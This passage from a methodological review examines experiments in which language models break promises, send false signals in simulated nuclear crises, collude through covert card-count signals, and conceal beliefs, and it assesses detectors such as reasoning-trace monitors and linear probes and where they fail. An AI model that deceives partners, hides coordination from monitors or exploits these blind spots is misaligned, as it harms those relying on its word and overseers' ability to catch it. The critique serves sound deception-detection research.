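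The appendix makes this doubtful. In Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where the selfish option was also the most profitable, models deviated selfishly in about three quarters and two thirds, respectively, of the scenarios that allowed it, which is close to the win-win rate. The lower average seems to come from games such as Weakest Link, where a selfish deviation may be available but a harmless one pays more. For example, if a player announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 4, it earns 2 by keeping its word, 3 by dropping to 3, which hurts the group, and 4 by dropping to 4, which doesn't. A model that drops to 4 counts as having passed up a selfish opportunity, but it may have just picked the largest payoff.

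The altruistic rate also needs careful interpretation, because most altruistic deviations involved no sacrifice. They came from the fishing game, where a deviation can count as altruistic only if keeping the promise would have collapsed the lake. The fisherman would then have earned nothing, so it gave up nothing by taking no fish to save the lake. Giving more than promised in Public Goods would have been a real sacrifice, but no model's majority answer was to do so. Llama 3.3 70B did make a sacrifice in Diner's Dilemma, where it ordered the cheap dish whenever it had announced the expensive one.

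### How much of this comes from the prompt?

Each model was instructed to make a strategic decision to "maximize your outcome", and the rules repeated that its goal was to maximise its payout. Neither the prompt nor the rules gave any reason to keep a promise. A model that gave up some of its payout to honour an announcement would have been disobeying its instructions, so the experiment measures how much weight models give a promise against an explicit order to earn as much as possible. It can't show what the same models would do for a user who asked them to negotiate honestly.

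Assigning the announcements gave every model the same temptations, which makes the comparison between models fair. But it also created an odd situation, because the models had not chosen what they announced. After being assigned an announcement of 0 fish, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 5 and wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". It had made no such plan, yet its explanation received the highest score for strategic awareness.

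Another model, GPT-5.1, assigned these awareness scores by rating the explanation for each of 20,428 broken promises from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic awareness). About half received a 1. Another 30% received a 3, for acknowledging the change in neutral words, and 16% received a 4 or 5. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly optimising their payoffs without reflection rather than deceiving deliberately.

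That may be right, but the explanations are weak evidence for it. The prompt specified "brief reasoning", and a model with only a sentence or two may leave out a promise it considered. The action also had to come before the reasoning, so some explanations may be justifications written after the choice. In one example, Qwen3 30B wrote that taking more fish than announced would violate its promise and concluded that 0 was the best choice, but its recorded action was to take 5. Either the model contradicted its own answer or the software misread it. As Shi and colleagues note, OpenAI also filters the reasoning it makes available, which could help explain why GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano appear so unaware.

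The scale can also overstate awareness, because a model can get a 5 just for using game theory. So the scores reflect what the models wrote about their announcements, but the share of broken promises that were deliberate could be well above or below 16%.

### Promises that the models write themselves

Shi and colleagues predicted that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own promises too. A companion paper, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested this on newer models. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in turn, read all the announcements, and chose an action in private. It then saw everyone's actions and rated its trust in each of the others.

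In groups made up of a single model, the prediction held in some games and failed badly in others. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% in Weakest Link. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link and 61.9% in Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% in the fishing game to 98.6% in El Farol. (The paper's abstract says that the same model can go from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, but the 0% and the 98.6% belong to different models.)

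Most broken promises followed a private plan that named a different action from the one announced. In the conditions with the most broken promises, over 90% did. This is better evidence of intent than the earlier awareness scores, because the model wrote the plan before it made the promise. However, the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which hints that the two could differ. The model also reread its plan just before acting.

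GPT-5.2 was an exception in Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises. An agent that offers to volunteer there may hear another agent offer too and no longer see a need to volunteer itself, so many of these cases could be honest changes of plan.

A high rate of broken promises can also be harmless. In Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, much as the older Llama model had done with assigned announcements. They earned 2.99 each per round, close to the 3 they would earn if everyone ordered the cheap dish. The GPT-5.2 agents broke almost as many promises, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each.

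Some of the agents kept more of their promises as they gained experience. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every promise in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their promises in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the last rounds. But in Volunteer's Dilemma, the share of promises GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to over 30%.

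Agents that announced their choices honestly did not always cooperate. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in Diner's Dilemma, nearly all five agents at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were all truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoff stayed at 2. GPT-5.2 kept breaking its promises when it played only with copies of itself, so adding one Claude agent was apparently enough to change what it announced, but not what it ordered.

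Llama did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one about 30% of the time with GPT-5.2 and about half the time with Claude, compared with nearly always in all-Llama groups. So Llama did respond to its partners, though not enough to protect itself, rather than ordering the cheap dish whoever it was with. It usually earned even less when it announced last, after everyone else's promises, which fits the idea that it relied on those promises too much.

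Promises can also go wrong because a model misunderstands the game. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studies apologies between agents in repeated games. In one trial, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated, which looks like a broken promise. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation, which looks like a mistake about what the options meant. Both could leave the other player worse off. Other agents in the same experiments announced cooperation and followed through, and a few trials aren't enough to estimate how common either outcome is.

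### How do people compare?

Payoffs also affect whether people keep their promises. The students in Charness's experiment mostly kept their word in the Stag Hunt and mostly broke it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But other research suggests that making a promise can itself give people some motivation to keep it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) on promises as a form of psychological commitment. They also cite older experiments in which groups that discussed a dilemma defected much less, largely because people made commitments during the discussion and kept them. If so, a person may keep a promise even when breaking it would bring a higher payoff, which most models in the one-shot games rarely did.

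Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment with 234 people. Some played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2 and others against another person. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added almost nothing.

In the reported results, participants honoured 94 to 98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures pool people's messages with GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2 wrote nearly all the relevant ones, so they should not be taken as a human benchmark. People wrote only about 23 of the 441 conditional promises behind the 94% figure, and at most about 14 of the 108 threats that could be tested. The results therefore mainly show that GPT-5.2 kept its promises to cooperate but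 often did not carry out its threats to punish defection.

The same model broke almost every promise to copies of itself in Diner's Dilemma. Its human partners were less reliable than the model in the games with chat, where they defected first in 82 to 95% of the cases in which cooperation broke down.

GPT-5.2 had a good reason to keep its word, though. A player who defected against a cooperating partner got 37 points instead of 30, a gain of 7. If the partner then stopped cooperating for good, the player got 17 instead of 30 in every later round. With four more rounds to come on average, the expected loss was 52 points. A player trying only to maximize its points would keep its promise here, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would keep a promise when breaking it would earn more points. To compare people and models directly, a study would need both to make the same promises in the same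 game, with the same incentive to break them.

### Messages that make behaviour steadier

In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, messages seem to help much more. Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four kinds of two-player game for ten rounds, in six settings such as business and friendship. In half of the 19,200 planned games, the players sent each other one short sentence before each move.

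The main measure was how often a player switched actions from one round to the next. Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. They also raised joint cooperation from 42% to 72% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 56% to 83% in the Stag Hunt.

Much of the average reduction in switching comes from two models. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched in more than 90% of cases because they usually alternated between A and B throughout. They did this even in Harmony, a game where A is the better choice whatever the other player does. A player choosing at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have avoided repeating the last letter they wrote, and they didn't test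 whether swapping the labels would change the pattern. Messages may therefore have reduced switching by disrupting a response to the format as well as by helping the players coordinate.

To find out which features of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced only the latest message. They read off the model's probability of choosing A in each round. If this is *p* in one round and *q* in the next, the expected rate of switching is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with showing no message. A negative number means the text increased switching.

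| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The model's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated text, such as "The sky is blue" | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| The same unrelated text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The content of the message mattered for Qwen. When the text appeared to come from the partner, a real message reduced switching by 21 points more than a remark about the sky. But Qwen's own message worked just as well under the partner's name, even though it contained no information about the partner's intentions, so the message doesn't seem to have reduced switching by revealing the partner's plans. Falcon did about as well with unrelated text as with a real message. In Gemma and Granite, the latest message had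 little effect on its own, so Granite's large overall change must have come from something that built up over the game, such as its own earlier messages.

The models' responses also depended on recent behaviour. In a second test, Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last move and showed a message promising to pursue either mutual benefit or the partner's own score. After the partner had chosen A, Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher with the selfish message than with the friendly one. After the partner had chosen B, it was 24 points lower. A is the cooperative move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in that game a clash between the message and the partner's last move may have increased switching.

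A third test changed the models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Lorè and colleagues averaged the activations after friendly messages and after selfish messages, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a direction *d*. They then let Qwen and Falcon play new games of Prisoner's Dilemma while removing this direction from the activations *h* before every move:

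*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

*h* · *d* measures how far the activations point along *d*, so the subtraction removes everything along that direction. The models still produced their messages normally. Removing the direction at layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's switching by 58 points. Removing it at layer 18 or earlier did not clearly raise switching.

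So the models' steady play depended on something in those later layers, but it is less clear what. Friendly and selfish messages also point to different moves, so the direction may partly represent a preference for A over B. Lorè and colleagues didn't remove a random direction for comparison in these full games either, so they can't rule out that removing another direction would have disrupted play just as much.

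These results are consistent with the broken promises in the one-shot games. The prompt told the players not to reveal their chosen action in their messages. A player could write that it hoped both sides would do well, but it wasn't supposed to write "I will choose A", so there was no specific promise to keep or break. The main measure also compares each move with the same player's previous move, whereas the promise experiments compare it with an announcement. A player that promised to cooperate in every round but always defected would break every promise without ever switching moves.

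The Llama agents in Diner's Dilemma cooperated steadily, ordering the cheap dish in almost every round, but nearly everything they announced was false.

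## How is a gap between signal and action measured?

The Llama agents had only two dishes to choose from, so each announcement was either true or false. In Payne's crises, every option has a value, so a gap between signal and action also has a size and a direction. GPT-5.2's last three turns in the regime-survival game against Gemini show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Turn | Signal | Recorded action | Gap |
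|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 0 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | −270 |
| 19 | 725 | 1000 | +275 |

The *match rate* is one in three. The *signed gap*, which is the action minus the signal, averages about +2 points, but only because two large gaps with opposite signs cancel out. Ignoring signs, the average gap is 182 points, so the signed average alone would make the signaller look very accurate when it is not.

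A signed average therefore shows only whether a player's actions tend to fall above or below the signal. The match rate counts gaps of 60 and 600 points as the same failure. The shares of actions above and below the signal add the direction of these failures, but not their size.

Payne reports all of these measures for signals except the average size of the gap, which he gives only for forecasts. His other figures imply a minimum for it. Gemini fell at least 50 points short of its signal on 25.8% of its actions, a shortfall of at least 12.9 points when averaged over all its actions. Its signed gap still averaged +14, so its overshoot, averaged the same way, must have been at least 26.9 points. Adding the two gives an average gap size of about 40 points or more. The same calculation gives at least 38 points for Claude, so the two models may have been about equally inaccurate, although Claude's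 signed average is nearly twice Gemini's.

An action below the signal isn't necessarily restrained, either. Payne calls GPT-5.2's pattern "conservative deception" because its signed average is negative. But in a first-strike game, according to Gemini's output, GPT-5.2 had signalled its final nuclear warning (950) three turns in a row while increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons. The final warning is only a threat, so a player that signals it and then launches several tactical strikes (725) has done more than it said it would, even though its gap is −225.

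### The uneven ladder

Payne's 50-point rule for a match is lenient for conventional actions and strict for nuclear ones, because the rungs are close together at the bottom of the ladder and far apart near the top.

| Signal | Action | Gap in points | Gap in rungs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal protests (3) | Border incursions (50) | +47 | +5 | Match |
| Military posturing (40) | Full-scale assault (80) | +40 | +4 | Match |
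| Full-scale assault (80) | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125) | +45 | +3 | Match |
| Tactical nuclear strike (450) | Nuclear attack on a homeland base (575) | +125 | +1 | Above signal |

The six options from border incursions (50) to all-out conventional war (100) are within 50 points of one another, so if a player stays in this range, its actions will always match its signals, even if it picks both at random. Random signals and actions would match 72% of the time across all twelve options from 0 to 100, but only 16% of the time across the eight options from 250 to 1000.

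This also makes it hard to compare models. GPT-5.2 had the highest match rate, but some of its apparent honesty may come from fighting conventionally. In open-ended games its average action was 78, in the middle of the lenient range, while Claude's was 187.

The rule is also ambiguous for gaps of exactly 50 points, because Payne defines a match as a gap within 50 points and an excess as a gap of 50 points or more. His percentages add up to 100, so he must have put these cases in one category or the other, but he doesn't say which. They may not be rare, since one of them is the step from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125) to moving them forward (175).

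The 50-point rule may explain part of Claude's reputation for being reliable at low stakes and deceptive at high stakes. Suppose a player's action is one rung above its signal 65% of the time, at every level of the ladder, and equal to its signal otherwise. If gaps of exactly 50 count as matches, the player would score as follows.

| Level of action | Match rate of the one-rung player | Match rate of Claude |
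|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 100% | 84% |
| 200 to 500 | 35% | 27% |
| Above 500 | 35% | 40% |

The imaginary player has the same habit everywhere, yet it appears honest at low stakes and deceptive at high stakes. The rule could therefore produce most of the contrast in Claude's figures without any change in Claude's behaviour, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. If Claude had only ever exceeded its signals by one rung, its average gap could hardly have been above +20 points, but it was +27. Some of its jumps must have been bigger, like the one on turn 40.

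Counting rungs instead of points would make a one-rung gap count the same at both ends of the ladder. Claude's gap on turn 40 (175 to 850) and GPT-5.2's on turn 18 (350 to 80) are both six rungs, but in points the first is two and a half times the second. Payne doesn't report gaps in rungs, but he has published his full results, so a recount is possible. It would be the most direct test of whether Claude really became less reliable as the stakes rose.

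Counting the gaps in rungs would also have problems. It would treat the step from comprehensive sanctions to large-scale exercises as equal to the step from a tactical nuclear strike to an attack on the enemy's homeland. A designer who split conventional war into twenty options instead of eleven would also get larger gaps from the same behaviour. Neither points nor rungs necessarily match the severity a model assigned to an action, because the models never saw the ranking. A model could reasonably treat a final warning as milder than several nuclear strikes, although Payne ranks it higher. Reporting both rungs and points makes sense, as does counting separately how often a player announced a conventional action and took a nuclear one, or announced a threat and carried out a strike.

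### Grouping turns by the action taken

The figures for Claude at different levels also depend on how Payne grouped the turns. His table is labelled only "Level", but he refers to "high-level actions", so he apparently grouped them by action rather than signal. With this grouping, high actions will tend to exceed their signals even if the player is equally honest at every level.

Suppose a player signals a conventional assault on 180 turns and a nuclear threat on 20. After either signal, it takes the signalled action 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time.

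| | Conventional action | Nuclear action | Kept its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled conventional (180 turns) | 162 | 18 | 90% |
| Signalled nuclear (20 turns) | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| Share of actions that matched the signal | 99% | 50% | |

The player is 90% reliable in both rows when we sort by signal. If we sort by action instead, it seems almost perfectly honest when it fights conventionally and deceptive half the time when it goes nuclear. This is because conventional signals are so much more common that the small share the player breaks makes up half of all nuclear actions.

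Claude's turns were similarly lopsided. Payne gives percentages instead of counts, but the counts below match every percentage he reports for Claude, overall and by level.

| Level of action | Turns | Matched | Below signal | Above signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 146 | 123 | 19 | 4 |
| 200 to 500 | 30 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Above 500 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

It is reasonable to ask how often Claude's serious escalations came with an adequate warning. If these counts are right, about two thirds did not, since Claude did more than it had announced on 30 of its 45 turns at 200 or above.

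An opponent knows what Claude signalled and wants to predict what Claude will do, and the 84% doesn't help with that. Claude's turn 40, for example, counts as a deception at high stakes when sorted by action, but as a false signal at low stakes when sorted by signal. The 29 other large excesses and the 19 low actions that fell short could also belong in either group, depending on what Claude had signalled. Claude's true match rate after signals below 200 could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to about 95%. If it were near 70%, it would be hard to say that Claude was building trust.

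### Accidents that look like broken promises

GPT-5.2's gap of +275 on turn 19 came entirely from the accident rule, because the model chose the same nuclear campaign (725) that it had signalled. If we use the chosen action instead of the one the accident rule produced, the gap on that turn is zero, the average over the last three turns changes from +2 to −90, and the only false signal left is the threat that GPT-5.2 didn't carry out.

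Payne doesn't say whether his match rates use the chosen or the recorded action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that his chart of the models' actions includes the accidental escalations without marking them, so the gaps probably include them too.

Accidents could make up a substantial share of the excesses. There were 46 accidents, and the published rates imply that the three models exceeded their signals roughly 105 times. Not every accident creates an excess, since some will have hit players that had already gone beyond their signals or fallen short of them. But even if only half did, more than a fifth of the apparent deceptions in this direction would be caused by the software.

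The accidents were also more frequent than the paper's phrase "small probability" suggests. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and the final turns of the 21 games can add at most 42 more. So accidents affected about 15 to 17% of nuclear-level actions, although the rules allow at most a 15% chance. Either the models rated the risk of miscalculation as high almost every time, or some of the counts are slightly wrong.

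Sorting turns by action magnifies the effect of accidents. Suppose a player always tries to do what it announces but has a 10% chance of an accident on each turn. It chooses to move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) on 100 turns and to make a nuclear threat (350) on 10. Accidents will lift about 10 of the 100 moves into the range from 200 to 500, where they join only about 9 threats unaffected by accidents. Slightly more than half of the player's recorded actions in that range will then exceed its signals, even though it never chose to exceed them. Claude's actions in that range exceeded its signals 70% of the time, so accidents are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but we can't subtract them because Payne doesn't break them down by model.

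An accident can also hide a false signal. If a player signals a homeland strike (575) but chooses only a tactical strike (450), an accident that raises the action by one rung will make it match the signal.

### A procedure

Each turn needs three entries: the signal, the chosen action and the realised action. The gap between the signal and the chosen action is the right measure for judging the player. Its opponent experiences the gap between the signal and the realised action, so that gap is the right one for studying how opponents form their opinion of the player. Payne's data include accidents, so it should be possible to separate the two gaps there.

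Before running the games, the researcher should write down what counts as a match, how to treat gaps that fall exactly on the boundary, and whether to sort turns by signal or by action. Using a strict main rule, such as "the same rung", and a looser one as a check would show whether a result depends on the threshold. It would also help to ask the models beforehand to rank the options by severity. If a model's ranking differs from the designer's, some of its apparent excesses may be misunderstandings.

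The same applies to the labels in the players' memory panel. Payne doesn't give the threshold for calling a past turn a match. If it is also 50 points, an opponent that was told to expect military posturing and then suffered a full-scale assault will have read that the signal matched the action.

**A control condition can remove the gain from lying.** Some gaps would occur without deception, because a model may pick a different option the second time it considers the same situation. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by running the same crisis but telling the model that nobody will read its signals. If a model exceeded its signal on 40% of nuclear turns when the opponent reads them and on 30% when nobody does, only the difference of 10 percentage points would count as evidence of an attempt to mislead. Taylor and Bergen did something similar by letting the other player move before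 the model wrote its message.

The games should otherwise be identical. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes the War on the Rocks experiment, in which the crisis escalated further once one side had a new objective.

**Report uncertainty by game.** Turns within a game aren't independent. A player that has started a nuclear exchange will face much the same situation on the next turn, and it can also see its own history. If a player has *n* turns in total, *m* turns per game, and a correlation of *r* between turns in the same game, the turns carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

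*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Claude had about 191 turns, an average of nearly 14 per game (counting the two sides of its game against itself separately). Payne gives no figure for the correlation between turns in the same game, but if it were 0.3, the 191 turns would provide only about as much information as 40 independent ones. The margin of error on Claude's match rate of 72% would then grow from 6 percentage points to 14. Even without any correlation, the nine excesses in Claude's 15 turns with actions above 500 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

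Long games can also dominate an average. Two of GPT-5.2's games lasted 40 turns, and one of them was against itself, so both sides' actions count. The two games supply about 120 of its roughly 280 actions. In the game against itself, neither side went above 125, and matches are easy to get at those levels.

A simple remedy is to resample whole games. The researcher draws 13 games at random from the 13 that Claude played, allowing repeats, and calculates the match rate. After doing this a few thousand times, the researcher takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as a rough confidence interval. With so few games, the interval will be wide and not very reliable. Longer games won't narrow it much, so ten more short games would help more than a hundred extra turns in the existing ones.

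## Can a false signal be detected before the action?

A gap between signal and action shows up only after the action, which is too late for a player who had to respond to the signal. To judge a signal in time, another player can look at the sender's record and at what the sender would gain by lying. Whoever runs the model may also be able to read its reasoning trace or, with access to its activations, look for signs of deception in them.

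### The sender's record

The simplest method is to count how many of the sender's earlier signals were true, but Payne's models see only five past turns. If the chance of a false signal is the same every turn, a sender whose signals are false 10% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean five-turn record, and one whose signals are false 30% of the time has a 17% chance. The more reliable sender is therefore only about 3.5 times as likely to produce a clean record.

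A longer record may not help if the sender behaves differently when more is at stake. Suppose one kind of sender always keeps its word and another keeps it only in minor matters. While the crisis stays minor, both have the same perfect record, so even a hundred true signals don't help a receiver tell which kind it is facing. Claude had a similar problem in the contest over minerals, when GPT-5.2 went nuclear after five turns of accurate signals. Earlier turns with similar stakes would be better evidence, but in a crisis there may not be any.

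### What the sender would gain

Incentives can warn a receiver even if the sender has never lied before. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used them to look for lies in Diplomacy, the negotiation game that Cicero played. A player there often proposes a deal, asking for one move and promising another in return. The researchers judged such deals with the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. They calculated three quantities:

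- *Bait* is what the receiver gains by accepting the deal instead of following its own plan, if the sender keeps its word.
- *Switch* is what the receiver loses if it accepts and the sender then breaks its word.
- *Edge* is what a sender that breaks its word gains from the receiver's acceptance.

We can work these out for the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the payoffs given at the start. Suppose B proposes that both players cooperate, A had been planning not to, and B would not cooperate if it broke its word.

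| | Bait | Switch | Edge | B's deception incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

In the Stag Hunt, if A accepts B's offer, B gets 5 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. The offer still looks suspicious because all three quantities are positive. Edge shows only that a lying B would want A to believe it, which is why the announcement fails Farrell and Rabin's self-signalling test. It doesn't show whether B would rather lie than keep its word, so a detector should probably use the deception incentive as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B gains by lying, but the offer isn't tempting because A would do better to defect even if B were sincere.

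In the full detector, software translates each message into a list of proposed moves, and a small neural network combines the three quantities with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people who had marked their own lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, so its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that were lies, was 95%. But the messages contained 80 lies, so its *recall*, the share of lies it caught, was only 24%.

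The software missed 61 lies. In 41 of them, it had found no proposed moves to evaluate; these were other kinds of lies, such as false excuses and feigned loyalty. Correcting the translations by hand raised recall only to 30%. The one false alarm was a message in which Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

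In a larger collection of games, some with Cicero as a player, reviewers compared flagged messages with the orders the senders then gave. Precision fell to 73%. Recall is unknown because nobody had labeled the lies in these games.

We can't tell from a sender's incentives how much weight it gives them. In Shi and colleagues' Public Goods game, players always profited from breaking a promise to contribute. GPT-5-mini broke every such promise, but Qwen3 30B broke none, so a detector that flagged all of them as false would have been wrong every time about Qwen3 30B.

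### Language models as lie detectors

A language model can also judge a message directly. Wongkamjan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the state of the board, the message and the moves that Cicero expected from the sender, and asked whether the message was deceptive. The model flagged 45.5% of all messages. It caught 55% of the lies, but only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, compared with 8% of all messages, so a flag gave the receiver almost no information. The model tended to treat any difference between the proposed and the expected moves as deception, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves.

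Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and stronger ones may well do better. But they can also fail when the deception isn't visible in the text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) had models play blackjack while some of them secretly shared card counts through innocent-looking public signals. Strong Claude models that read the transcripts couldn't tell these games from honest ones unless the researchers showed them examples of such signals. When Claude Sonnet instead had examples of collusion in committee discussions, it caught 11 of 20 cases.

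Players in hidden-role games can also deceive without saying anything false. In Among Us, a few impostors pretend to be ordinary crew members while the crew tries to identify them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 such games between language models and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. A detector that checks whether statements are false would miss much of this deception.

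Detection may not keep up as models improve. Rose and colleagues cite Curvo (2025), a study of hidden-role games that found that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Gara (2023) in which stronger models deceived more effectively, mainly because they argued more persuasively. A judge that is itself a language model might be persuaded in the same way.

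### What a reasoning trace can show

If a model writes that it will announce one action and take another, a reader has strong evidence of a false signal before the model acts. Anyone reading the private plans in *When Agents Lie*, for example, could have predicted most of the broken promises. But the prompt in that experiment asked for a plan, and many designs don't ask for one.

A trace that doesn't mention the promise at all is harder to interpret. The model may never have considered the promise, or it may have taken it into account without writing this down. The low awareness scores in Shi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with both possibilities. A reader can conclude that the text gave no warning, but not that the model was unaware of its promise or that it was hiding something.

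The more often false signals come with a written plan to break the sender's word, the more reassuring a trace without such a plan should be. Suppose 10% of signals are false, and honest senders never write such a plan. If 90% of false signals come with one, a trace without one lowers the chance that the signal is false from 10% to 1.1%. If only 1% do, the chance falls only to 9.9%. Rose and colleagues report a similarly low rate in one environment where models colluded without instructions to do so. The models put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

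Changing the announcement is a better way to find out whether it affected the action than checking whether the model mentions it. An explanation that omits the announcement may well be accurate for a model that takes the same action whatever it has announced, as GPT-5-mini did in Public Goods, but it would be misleading for a model whose actions change with its announcements.

The most direct recent test of trace monitoring is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained 13 models to conceal something. One group, for example, had learned to assume that the user was a woman. When asked about the user's gender, these models wrote in their reasoning that they knew it and should deny knowing it, then answered that they had no information. GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning and the answer and rated its confidence that the model had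 lied. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This is probably too optimistic for other models. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, because they needed evidence that the model held it. That selection favored a judge that reads the reasoning. They also warn that monitoring may become harder if more capable models gain more control over what they write in their reasoning.

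### What probes find inside the model

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes about its intentions. It is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Researchers usually build one like this:

1. They collect examples of honest and deceptive answers and run them through the model.
2. They record the activations *h* at one layer of the model.
3. They fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w* · *h* + *b* is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The probe is *linear* because the score is just a weighted sum of the activations.
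4. They average the scores over an answer and set a threshold, for instance so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless answers.
5. They test the probe on deception that wasn't in the training data.

Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors used this approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney and colleagues describe the training examples as simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The paper reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms.

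Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold by pooling the scores of individual tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) instead of first averaging them over each answer. When they set the threshold as the original paper describes, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original probe presumably had a false-alarm rate above 1%.

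Many later studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the probability that a random deceptive answer gets a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scored up to 1.000 on deception like that in their training data, but at best 0.722 on new kinds. Most still did very well on a new test set in which, as in their training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions before them differed. When the answers differed, the best score was 0.706. The probes may therefore have partly learned to recognise an instruction to deceive.

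von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked into this more closely. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones quite well, but a probe could do this just by noticing which character the prompt described. The researchers therefore also put both answers after the same character prompt.

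In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. For example, a model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets might give "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUROC scores for three probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The "did you lie?" probe, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when the model is asked that question after its answer.

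| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Wrong answer follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.17 is far worse than guessing, so this probe was responding strongly to something other than truth, most likely whether the model was following instructions. The new probe avoided this problem because its training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, but it may still have other weaknesses. On a different model, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so there must be other causes of error that nobody has identified.

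In a game, a model that sends a false signal may be following its instructions, for example to maximise its payoff or to play a cunning leader. A probe that partly detects disobedience could therefore give the false signal a lower score than an honest one.

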